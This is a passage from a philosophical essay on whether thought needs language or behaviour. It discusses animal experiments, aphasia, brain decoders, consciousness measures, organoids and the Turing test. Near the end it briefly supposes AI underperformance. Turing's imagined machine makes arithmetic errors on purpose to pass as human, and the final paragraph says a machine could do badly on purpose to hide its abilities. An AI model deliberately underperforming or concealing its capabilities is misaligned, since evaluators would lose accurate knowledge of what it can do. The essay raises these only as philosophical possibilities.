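Malcolm used the dog to show that animals think, but he titled his paper *Thoughtless Brutes* (1972). He distinguishes between thinking that something is so and having the thought that it is so. We readily say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, but not that the thought "The cat is up the oak" occurred to it. Malcolm holds that it makes no sense to attribute such thoughts to a creature without language. People also often think things without having the corresponding thought. A woman who steps around a puddle thinks it is wet, but she need not have said so to herself. In Malcolm's opinion, Descartes denied that animals have minds because he took everything mental to involve the sort of thoughts that people put into words.

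This distinction is close to the one between a standing belief and an occurrent thought. If Malcolm is right, animals have something like beliefs but never work anything out. But his evidence is mainly what English speakers would say about a dog, and they may hesitate to say it has a thought simply because they can't tell what is going through its mind. He had argued similarly about dreams. Even in people, thoughts probably don't have to come in words. Someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door may imagine turning it and see that it won't.

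### Separating inference from simpler learning

The dog at the oak may only have learned that barking at trees is rewarding. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus reportedly told of a hunting dog that came to a place where three paths met, sniffed at two of them, and ran down the third without sniffing. The dog may have reasoned that its quarry had taken one of the three paths and had not taken either of the first two, or it may have been in a hurry. Experimenters can often distinguish reasoning from habit by arranging a situation in which the two would lead to different actions.

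Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free ones. When they returned the lever, pressing it delivered nothing. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than the others.

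If food had only strengthened a habit of pressing at the sight of the lever, the two groups should have pressed equally, because no rat had pressed the lever and then become ill. The rats also couldn't learn anything new about the pellets during the test, because none came. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with a dislike of the pellets that they had acquired elsewhere. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich describes ordinary psychology as explaining animals in this way, with beliefs and desires interacting to produce further desires. In later work, Adams found that rats with much more practice kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. So the same movement can come from a habit or from something more like a decision, and an observer can't tell which from the movement alone.

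Josep Call (2004) gave 30 great apes a simpler version of the hunting dog's problem. He hid food in one of two cups. When the experimenter shook only the empty cup, which made no sound, the apes tended to choose the other one, even though they had neither seen nor heard the food. Control tests indicated that they did not simply prefer noisy cups or avoid cups that moved silently, and that they had not learned a rule during the experiment.

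These apes might treat each cup as a place where the food may be and then stop considering the one they find empty, without any thought that corresponds to "or". Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, argues that there is no good evidence that animals, or children who cannot yet talk, reason by disjunctive syllogism ("It is in A or B; it is not in A; so it is in B").

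Shilpa Mody and Carey designed a harder test in 2016 to exclude that explanation. An experimenter hides one reward in A or B and another in C or D, then shows that A is empty. B is now certain to hold a reward, while C and D each have an even chance. Someone who only crosses out A has no reason to prefer B. Children of two and a half failed this test, though older ones passed. Irene Pepperberg and colleagues, Carey among them, reported in 2019 that a grey parrot named Griffin passed it, but Griffin had years of training with English words. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) reported that monkeys without such training also passed.

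Carey may be right that animals do not use logical symbols, but Call's apes could still have worked out where the food was. Bermúdez suggests that an animal can reason by exclusion if it treats "present" and "absent" as contraries and has learned that when food is absent from one place, it is present in another. Such an animal need not understand "or" and "not" in general, but it infers one piece of information from another rather than only associating a sound with a reward.

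Another experiment bears on whether animals can think about beliefs, which both Davidson and Bermúdez deny. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) showed apes films in which a man watched something being hidden, then went away while it moved. When he came back to search, the apes tended to look first toward the place where he would wrongly expect it to be. They might have been relying on a rule that people search where they last saw things, so in a 2019 study Kano's group had the man stand behind a screen that looked the same to all the apes. Some apes had learned from experience that they could see through such a screen, and others that it was opaque. Only the second group expected him to be mistaken. This isn't decisive, because apes may keep track of what others have *seen* without having any idea of belief, but it makes step 3 of Davidson's argument harder to take for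 granted.

### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

For years elephants failed a standard test of insight in which experimenters put food out of reach and provided sticks. Some chimpanzees use a stick to get the food. The elephants did not, although they handle sticks easily in other situations.

Preston Foerder and colleagues (2011) suspected that the stick test favored animals with hands. An elephant finds food by smelling and feeling with its trunk, and holding a stick in the trunk interferes with both. They hung food overhead and gave three Asian elephants sticks and other objects. One elephant, a seven-year-old named Kandula, rolled a large plastic cube under the food and stood on it, with no sign of trial and error beforehand. When the experimenters moved the cube away, he fetched it.

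The linguist Noam Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of a language "competence" and her use of it "performance", which tiredness or a poor memory can spoil. Psychologists now apply the distinction to abilities in general. Kandula had the competence that the test with sticks was meant to measure, but he had no good way to show it in that test. His success is weaker evidence about the other two elephants, who may have lacked the idea or not been interested.

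An animal can also fail a test because the task doesn't match its motives. Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy (1996) found that young chimpanzees begged for food about as often from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone who could see them, which suggested that they did not understand seeing. But chimpanzees are more used to competing for food than to having others help them get it. When Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) had low-ranking chimpanzees compete with dominant ones, the low-ranking chimpanzees went more often for food that a barrier hid from their rival than for food the rival could see.

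Someone could misuse this distinction to excuse any failure, even claiming that a stone failed a test of insight because it had no interest in food. The excuse is credible only when there is independent reason for it, such as what is known about elephants' trunks, and when it predicts that the animal would pass a better test. Animals can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for tapping out the answers to sums, was responding to small movements of his questioners' heads.

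People with aphasia are often misjudged in the same way as the elephants. MIT's *Separating logic and language* notes that they may still play chess, solve sudoku puzzles and run the family's finances, while others mistake their difficulty in communicating for a difficulty in thinking.

### Arithmetic without grammar

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. They still understood many single words, but none could put together a clause. They heard or read sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man. The arithmetic tasks also required attention to the order of terms, for instance to give different answers to 59 − 13 and 13 − 59.

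| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences matched to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences matched to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtractions in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Multiplying by 13, 15 and 18 (out of 36) | 36 | 32 | 33 |
| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The problems with brackets required something like grammar. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), ignoring the brackets and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. The men made many errors on these problems, but only seven of the errors came from ignoring the brackets in this way. They could also keep producing numbers within a limit. S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, then changed his method and wrote 2.997 and 2.999.

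They probably weren't silently calculating in English. When S.A. heard a number between 20 and 100, he matched it to the right digits only 46% of the time, yet he made no mistakes in the unfamiliar multiplication tables. He could presumably have worked out 17 times 19 on paper, though he might not have been able to say the answer aloud. Varley and colleagues allow that language and arithmetic might share a mechanism for handling structure that the damage had cut off from words but not from numerals.

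Varley later joined a study of logical reasoning that included two men with severe aphasia, G.S. and a man who is evidently the same S.A., by then 78. In Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, the two men saw one list of digits turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, in line with people without brain damage. Both also scored well above the average for their age on a test of completing patterns of shapes.

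Neither man took a test of pure deduction, because the study's test used sentences. Healthy volunteers took it in a scanner, and their language areas responded no more strongly to hard deductions than to easy ones. Finding rules produced a small extra response in those areas, but the effect of reading sentences was several times larger.

### The dispute over language as a tool for thought

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) reviewed evidence of this kind in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* and concluded that language is not necessary for any form of thought that researchers have tested. Some people with severe aphasia can solve arithmetic and logic problems, plan, find their way around and understand what other people believe. In healthy people, the brain's language areas show little activity during such tasks.

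Critics point to studies of larger groups. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not. Those with aphasia averaged 35% on a task that involved putting pictures in order to tell a story, compared with 61% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant on a task that required less reasoning, spotting what was missing from a drawing, once the researchers allowed for factors such as age and the size of the injury.

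The contrast between the tasks is less clear than this suggests. The patients with aphasia also averaged 49% against 69% on the missing parts, and a larger share of them fell into the clinically impaired range on that task than on the stories. Their injuries were more than four times as large on average, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for that difference. Kean and colleagues add that a stroke can damage neighboring brain areas with different functions, so two abilities can decline together without depending on each other. One person who clearly has a kind of thought without language matters more than an average in judging whether that thought requires language.

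In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) found that difficulty with exact numbers after a stroke correlated closely with the severity of aphasia, while difficulty with rough quantities did not. Language therefore probably also helps people with arithmetic, usually by helping them handle exact numbers, even though S.A. could do without it.

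A more serious objection is that all three of Varley's men had learned arithmetic before they lost their grammar, and S.O. had been a professor with advanced mathematical training. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that language may have helped produce an ability even if, in adults, that ability relies on separate brain areas. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding other minds. Adults who have no number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live among people who count.

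Fedorenko and colleagues agree that language deprivation does harm but say that people who experience it can still learn mathematics and reason about causes. Baldo and colleagues describe a case that is harder to reconcile with this view, a deaf woman known as Chelsea who had no exposure to language until she was 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but poorly on tests of reasoning. Her difficulties may come from having no language, or from what she missed as a result, such as schooling and conversation.

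*Language and Thought* (2025) takes the middle position that language is not necessary for thought but makes some inferences much easier. This fits most of the evidence from animals and people with aphasia. It also allows that some thoughts may be impossible for anyone who has never learned a language, perhaps including the thought that 17 times 19 is exactly 323.

Davidson could accept all the findings about aphasia. S.A. talked with people for over forty years before his illness and still understood many words after it, so he had ample opportunity to acquire the concept of belief. Animals are better evidence against Davidson because they never had language, although it is harder to establish what they are thinking.

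### Behavior other than speech

The animals and the men with aphasia all behave in many ways, so their cases show at most that thinking does not require *linguistic* behavior. Rats press levers, apes choose cups, Kandula rolled his cube into place, and the men with aphasia wrote numerals and drew brackets. These cases don't count against Glock or anyone else who holds that thinking requires behavior of some kind.

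Testing in animals whether thinking requires any capacity for behavior would take an animal with neither language nor any means of acting, and such an animal could not press a lever or choose between two cups. A person with both severe aphasia and complete paralysis would pose a similar problem. Even if she were doing arithmetic in her head, she might not understand a request to imagine playing tennis during a brain scan.

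## Whether thought can be detected without relying on behavior

To find out whether a person with severe aphasia and complete paralysis was thinking, a doctor would need a test that didn't require her to follow instructions or move. Some people hope that brain measurements will provide one, because once researchers know what thinking looks like in the brain, they can look for it directly instead of relying on behavior. Skeptics reply that researchers learned what it looks like from people who could speak, press a button or describe their experiences afterwards, so every brain measure still relies indirectly on behavior.

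The skeptics are right that the measures were developed using people who could report their thoughts. Whether this matters depends on the reasoning used to extend the measures to people who can't.

### Decoding inner speech from implants

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people with paralysis. Three could make sounds but not intelligible speech, and the fourth, T17, could move only his eyes. On some trials the participants tried to say one of seven short words, and on others they only imagined saying it. For one woman, T12, a simple classifier identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say and 72.6% of those she imagined saying, compared with 14.3% expected from guessing. The activity for an imagined word mostly looked like a weaker version of the activity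 for trying to say it.

Three participants imagined saying whole sentences while a computer turned their brain signals into text. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Two of the participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was between 26% and 54%.

The participants were repeating sentences from a screen, so the researchers knew what the text should be. In other experiments, they looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. T12 memorized a row of three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, the researchers could decode the directions from signals in a speech area, presumably because she was repeating them to herself. They could not do so from the same area when she saw a single arrow, or a drawing of three connected lines to copy. When they told her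 to remember the arrows either as words or as a picture, she recalled every sequence correctly, but the signals were stronger when she used words. This is some evidence against Watson's view that thinking is largely talking to oneself. It also means that a decoder of inner speech can miss a person who is thinking in pictures.

Two other participants counted shapes of a certain color in a grid. The decoder's numbers tended to rise during each trial, as they would if the participants were counting silently. The decoder predicted each number without regard to the one before it, so it could not have created the upward trend.

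Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about something like a favorite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the phrases because they had no on-screen sentence to compare them with, and so could not tell how well the phrases represented the participants' thoughts.

T17 was doing different things when he tried to speak and when he only imagined it, and the recordings distinguished the two even though his observable behavior was the same. A behaviorist might take some comfort from where the electrodes were, because *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* reports that the brain prepares for inner speech much as it prepares for a movement, and suggests that inner speech is "a kind of action". But even if inner speech is an action, it is not behavior, because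 it has no output.

### Decoding meaning from scans

In 2023 Tang, LeBel, Jain and Huth described a decoder that uses fMRI instead of implants, which require surgery. fMRI is too slow to follow single words, so the decoder decodes the gist. According to Scimex's *Mind-reading device can tell the story you're imagining*, the researchers trained it on three people, who each listened to 16 hours of stories, and it could then capture the meaning of new stories, of stories the participants imagined and of silent films. To check the results for imagined stories, the researchers had the participants tell the same stories aloud outside the scanner.

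Matuschak, in notes on an early version of the paper, gives word error rates of 92% to 94%. He points out that this figure is misleading for a decoder that aims at paraphrase, though it would mean near-total failure for one like Kunz's. When participants heard two stories at once, the decoder identified the meaning of the one they were attending to, according to Nature Asia. This is a better sign that it picks up more than sound.

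The decoder worked poorly on anyone but the person it was trained on, and people could defeat it. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that it could not reproduce a story when the listener silently named animals or told herself a different story. One of Putnam's X-worlders could presumably hide her thoughts in the same way, and a person who had never been able to cooperate could not have trained the decoder. More recent work has used cheaper recordings from far more people. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from 723 participants, but they were reading or listening, so the decoder recovered words that had reached them from outside.

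### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, does not require the person to hear, understand or do anything. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complicated the echo is. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the calculation. EEG electrodes record the response for 300 milliseconds. The researchers estimate where in the cortex it came from, then make a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, entering 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere. Finally they measure how far an algorithm can compress the table:

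PCI = *c* log₂ *L* / (*L H*)

Here *L* is the number of entries, *c* is roughly the number of different patterns needed to rebuild the table, and *H* is the entropy of the ones and zeros, which is highest when they are equally common. Dividing by *H* keeps a table from scoring low just because it has few ones. If the response dies out near the pulse, or the whole cortex responds in step, the table is repetitive and the score is low. The score is high when many areas respond in different ways.

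Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index in 2016 on 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious, either at the time or on waking. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anesthesia, in which people may have vivid experiences without responding. A cutoff, which Ingram gives as 0.31, separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error, but the researchers had chosen it to fit these same people, which made perfect separation easier to achieve. Patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some signs of awareness at the bedside, provide a better test. Of these patients, 94.7% scored above the cutoff, as did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state.

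Those nine may well be conscious, but nobody could confirm it. The index could also err the other way, by missing patients who are conscious. People who wake and report no experience may have had one and forgotten it, as dreamers do. If some of the "unconscious" measurements came from such people, the cutoff is too high.

PCI also doesn't show what a person is thinking. The woman multiplying 17 by 19 might get the same score if she were listening to the rain. A high score is evidence that someone is capable of experience, and a person with that capacity usually has thoughts, but the index doesn't detect them. Inner-speech and semantic decoders can detect particular thoughts, as long as the person thinks in a way the decoder was trained to recognize.

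### Inferring consciousness from a theory

A good enough theory of consciousness would let researchers skip the search for correlations and check directly whether a given brain has what consciousness consists in. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini compare what several theories imply about an "island of awareness", a conscious system that receives nothing from the senses and cannot express itself in movement.

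Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in it, so an island would be aware only if it could still form such representations. On the global workspace theory, it would need sudden, widespread bursts of activity linking the frontal and parietal parts of the brain, or parts that do the same job. Integrated information theory makes awareness a matter of degree, depending on how much the parts of a system affect one another. All three theories allow for islands of awareness, but externalists are unlikely to, because they think the physical basis of experience extends into the body and its surroundings.

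Theories of consciousness disagree about whether an isolated brain is conscious, so anyone who uses a theory to infer that it is has to choose among them. Mudrik (2025) treats comparing these theories as work still to be done. Most are also theories of experience and would not show that anyone was reasoning. The workspace theory comes closest, since information in the workspace is supposed to be available for reasoning and decisions. Researchers test all of these theories largely against what people report, so the skeptics' complaint about PCI applies to them too.

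### The calibration argument

However they obtain a measure, researchers apply it to an unresponsive patient by reasoning like this:

1. In people who can report, the measure is high when they are thinking (or conscious) and low when they are not.
2. The measure is high in this patient.
3. Whatever makes the measure go with thinking in those people also does so in her.
4. So she is probably thinking.

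The measurements in steps 1 and 2 cannot establish step 3, which extends the result from the volunteers to the patient. The patient differs from the volunteers at least in being unable to report. The measure may be high in ordinary volunteers because they are preparing to answer a question. Testing more volunteers wouldn't help, because all of them are both thinking and able to say so.

Some evidence comes from people who could not respond at the time but could describe their experiences later. Dreamers and people under ketamine are examples, and their PCI scores are high although they aren't preparing to answer anyone. Bayne and colleagues describe another group, patients with the most severe form of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which attacks the nerves outside the brain. These patients can lose all movement and much of their sensation, so that they seem brain-dead, yet some who recovered remembered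 having been vividly conscious. Similarly, T17's results resembled those of participants who could still make sounds, so losing the last of one's speech does not seem to disrupt the signals.

These cases answer part of Carnap's complaint that we can't check another mind the way we can open a second matchbox. Delayed reports can reveal thoughts that nobody could check for at the time. They can't do so for someone who never becomes able to report, and a skeptic may say that this is the case that matters.

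Bayne and colleagues compare the problem to validating the first thermometers. People originally judged heat by touch, and nobody would have trusted an instrument that disagreed with touch about boiling water or snow. But a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer while a thermometer in it hardly moves, and people came to trust the thermometer over their hands. They then measured temperatures too extreme to touch. They could do this because different kinds of thermometer agreed with one another and a theory of heat explained why. Measures of consciousness agree with one another to some extent, but they have little support from theory.

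Step 3 is very plausible for the paralyzed woman. Her injury damaged the path from her cortex to her muscles, but her cortex works as it did before. There is no particular reason to think this damage changes what a complicated echo in the cortex means. Step 3 is more doubtful in other cases.

### A hemisphere cut off from the rest of the brain

In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy, usually in children, by cutting the connections between a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain. They leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply intact. The child continues to talk and play using the other hemisphere. The isolated hemisphere cannot control movement and receives no sensory signals, except signals about smells in some patients.

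In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) compared EEG recordings of ten awake children before surgery and between six months and three years after it. The surgery had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. The researchers measured how steeply EEG power falls from slow rhythms to fast ones, a drop that is steeper in deep sleep and under anesthesia. They compared the results with those of 44 healthy children who had napped in a clinic.

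The connected side of the patients' brains looked awake. The isolated side had values between those of N2 sleep and N3, the deepest stage of non-REM sleep. Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness is absent or reduced in the isolated side.

Scans of surgically isolated hemispheres had given mixed evidence about whether they are conscious. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children, and a computer classifier matched the activity of their isolated hemispheres to that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after the operation and analyzed the isolated hemisphere in the eight whose damage largely spared the relevant regions.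 They found that the regions of the default-mode network, which become more active when people remember or daydream, still worked together. They consider this necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can persist in coma and under general anesthesia, so finding one is only weak evidence of awareness, though it removes a reason to deny it.

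The slow waves seem to be the stronger evidence, but they aren't conclusive either. In one large survey, people woken from N3 sleep reported no experience about 70% of the time, but many did report something. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have prominent slow waves while awake and conscious. The waves in the isolated cortex are also smaller and longer than those of sleep, and they come without spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

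This last difference makes step 3 doubtful. During sleep, slow waves appear when the brainstem reduces its stimulation of the cortex, and people can wake up and say whether they were dreaming. In the isolated hemisphere, slow waves appear because surgeons cut off that stimulation. The two conditions may be alike in what matters for experience, but no one can check by waking the hemisphere up. The patient can't report on it either, because she speaks with the other hemisphere and has no more access to the isolated one than her doctor does.

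Bauer and colleagues suggest measuring PCI in isolated hemispheres. Colombo and colleagues also favor stimulating the cortex, though Bayne and colleagues had warned that this carries a risk in a brain prone to seizures. Even a high score would not show whether the hemisphere was thinking anything in particular. A decoder could in principle reveal this, but Bayne and colleagues doubt that brain activity would correspond to content in the usual way in so unusual a brain.

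### Lab-grown neural tissue

The isolated hemisphere took part in a child's seeing, moving and perhaps talking before the operation, but neural organoids have no history of behavior. Researchers grow these small three-dimensional structures from human stem cells, and they develop some features of an immature brain. Their neurons fire, and some organoids produce waves that resemble the EEG of premature babies. Organoids have no blood vessels of their own, no sense organs and no muscles.

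The resemblance between an organoid's waves and those of premature babies gives the calibration argument little support. Premature babies can't report either, so nobody has established what the waves indicate in them. An organoid has never been awake in the ordinary sense, and it will never give a delayed report. Applying the PCI cutoff to it would mean using a number that researchers fitted to brains inside adult heads. Bayne and colleagues acknowledge that relying on human patterns could produce mistakes in both directions. An organoid might look conscious because of a superficial likeness, or might have experiences accompanied by quite different activity.

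They still think that a similar result from a well-grounded measure would be "highly suggestive" of consciousness. That seems too strong for an organoid. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), a published reply to their paper, raises the worry that they are describing complexity in the cortex rather than subjective experience. This worry is partly answered for patients, because complexity went with experience in people who could describe it, and the patients' brains are otherwise much like theirs, but an organoid would have little in common with those people besides a similar complexity score.

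Thought would be even harder to establish than consciousness. If an organoid passed every test of consciousness anyone could devise, the results still would not show that it was counting or remembering. According to some theories, thoughts get their content from a history of interacting with the world. If so, it is hard to see what an organoid's thoughts could be about.

### What the need for calibration implies about thinking

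Even if the skeptics are right that nobody could have learned to interpret a brain measure if people had never reported their thoughts, concluding that thinking consists in behavior, or requires it, would take a further premise. One candidate is the positivists' criterion of meaning, but it is no more credible here than in Carnap's argument or Malcolm's.

The conclusion would also be weaker than most behaviorists want. When a doctor measures a paralyzed patient's PCI, the doctor relies on other people's behavior to interpret the score. So even with the extra premise, the argument would not show that a thinker must behave or be disposed to behave. It could show at most that a thinker must belong to a kind whose members sometimes do, which is close to Lewis's view.

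The example of thermometers suggests that even this would be a mistake. People could calibrate the first thermometers only because they could feel warmth, but the center of the sun was hot before any creature could feel it. A defender of the behavioral requirement can answer that physicists now know what temperature is apart from how things feel, whereas nobody has a comparable account of thought. That is true, and a good reason to be cautious in making claims about organoids. But physicists once lacked such an account of temperature too, and heat didn't consist in sensations even then.

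The calibration argument also cannot refute someone who holds that thinkers must belong to a kind that behaves. He can accept every result from patients and dreamers, because they all belong to such a kind. If a piece of lab-grown tissue one day scored 0.5, he would deny step 3 and say that the score is not evidence of thought in something that has never been part of an acting animal. No further measurement on the tissue could show that he was wrong.

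## What a machine's failure on a test shows

A computer has even less in common with a human brain than lab-grown tissue does, so researchers can't simply apply a brain measure to it. People who want to know whether a machine thinks usually give it a task instead, and machines often fail. A machine may fail because it doesn't think, or it may think in a way the test doesn't detect.

### Turing's concession

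The most famous such test comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaces the question of whether machines can think with the question of how well one could play a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's part, and it does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as he was with the man.

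Turing considers the complaint that the imitation game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Machines, likewise, might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one" and replies only that it needn't trouble us if some machine can play the game well. The objection still applies to machines that fail.

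In another passage he says his criterion for thinking would be unsatisfactory if, contrary to his expectations, digital computers proved unable to play well. Someone who took passing to be necessary for thinking would have concluded instead that digital computers can't think.

Turing expected a machine that was good at the imitation game to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because an interrogator could unmask it by its accuracy. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error. A wrong answer could come from a machine that can't add or from one that is trying to pass as a person.

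### Moor and French on what failing means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that Floridi and Chiriatti (2020) hold that a machine that fails the test is not intelligent, but it suggests that they must have a different test in mind. If "intelligent" meant "passes the Turing test", failure would settle the matter. Block objects that this definition makes the test infallible by stipulation, so nobody could sensibly ask whether an intelligent machine had failed for some other reason. People often ask this sort of question about tests, and they sometimes find that the test was at fault.

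In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, the philosopher James Moor (2001) treats the game as an inductive test that provides evidence of thinking, rather than a definition of it. He had argued in 1976 that he believes other people think because this is part of a theory that explains what they do, and that he could in the same way come to know about a computer's thinking. On this view, passing a rigorous test gives good grounds for believing that a machine thinks, but later evidence can outweigh them, such as the discovery that a hidden human was operating it by remote control.

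Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, denies that this is what Turing meant. Moor treats the machine's answers as evidence of what goes on inside it, but in a 1952 radio discussion Turing agreed with his colleague Max Newman that one may not go behind the scenes and criticize how the machine reaches its answers. Proudfoot thinks Turing counted a computer as intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. But Proudfoot takes this to be sufficient for intelligence, not necessary, so on either reading a machine that fails may still be intelligent. Moor's suggestion could be a sensible way to use the test even if it wasn't Turing's.

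If Moor is right that passing a test can make it more likely that a machine thinks, then failing that test must make it less likely. Otherwise we could raise our estimate before giving the test, because no result would lower it.

French (1990) argues in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that failing the Turing test shows very little. He tells a story about a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify that something flies if they can't tell it apart from a seagull on a radar screen. Pebbles and soap bubbles fail this test, but so do helicopters, bats and albatrosses. The philosophers accept that "failing the Test proves nothing". French concludes that the Turing test tests only for intelligence as human beings practice it.

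French supports this with questions he calls subcognitive, which reveal associations that people form without noticing. People recognize "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", and an interrogator could time both players on such pairs. She could also ask them to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. French imagines a person just like us except that her eyes are on her knees. Cycling and walking through crowded hallways would be so different for her that her associations would give her away, though the position of her eyes has nothing to do with her intelligence.

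French thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could answer these questions as they do. That now looks too strong, since programs can learn many of the associations from the statistics of written language. A machine that has never hidden in a pile of leaves may still rate leaves much as a person would. Machines are therefore less certain to fail, but French's point that something intelligent could fail still holds, since a clever alien that had read nothing people wrote would do badly.

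The philosophers on the island are right that failing the Seagull Test doesn't prove that something can't fly. Failure can still be evidence that it can't, because most things that aren't seagulls, such as pebbles and furniture, don't fly. The evidence is weaker the more flying things the test misses.

### How a thinking machine could fail

A machine might fail a test because it has no way to show what is happening inside it. Turing describes a wheel that clicks through three positions, with a lamp that lights in only one of them. When the lamp is off, an observer can't tell from that alone which of the other two positions the wheel is in. Without the lamp, the wheel would still turn, but there would be no output. Similarly, the built creature that counts birds has no way to show its count.

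A test can also suit a different kind of mind from the one being tested, as French's questions do. The test with sticks suited animals with hands better than it suited elephants.

The way testers set up a task can hide an ability too. The best recent examples come from tests of what machines can do, and the organizations that ran them don't claim to have measured thought. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. An AI model plays through a "harness", software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

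In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's standard harness, which produced the lower score, let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness used OpenAI's memory features, which kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. These were the best scores with each harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced 99.9%, the model scored 54.8% with the standard harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

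Whether the 62.7% score was a mistake depends on what it is supposed to measure. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because a machine with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. The lower score may correctly reflect a weakness in keeping notes, but it was much too low as a measure of whether Astra could work out the rules of a new game. A chess player who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her notes to go by would also play worse, but we wouldn't infer that she didn't understand chess.

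A machine can fail a test even when its answer is right. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that companies have widely used to measure their models, relies on automatic tests to decide whether a model's code is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of the set, made up of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected working code.

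OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken as well. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable problems at 15% to 24%. Some tests required the exact names that the original programmers had given to parts of their code, which a model could only guess or have memorized.

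Training can also produce failures. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests or to say that it has no thoughts. A model trained to deny that it thinks will deny it whether or not it thinks, so the denial is evidence about its training, not its mind. The same is true of a model trained to say that it does think. In Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry, so the interrogator doesn't find out whether it could have written one.

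Finally, a machine could do badly on purpose if it had some reason to hide what it can do.

### How much a failure lowers the probability

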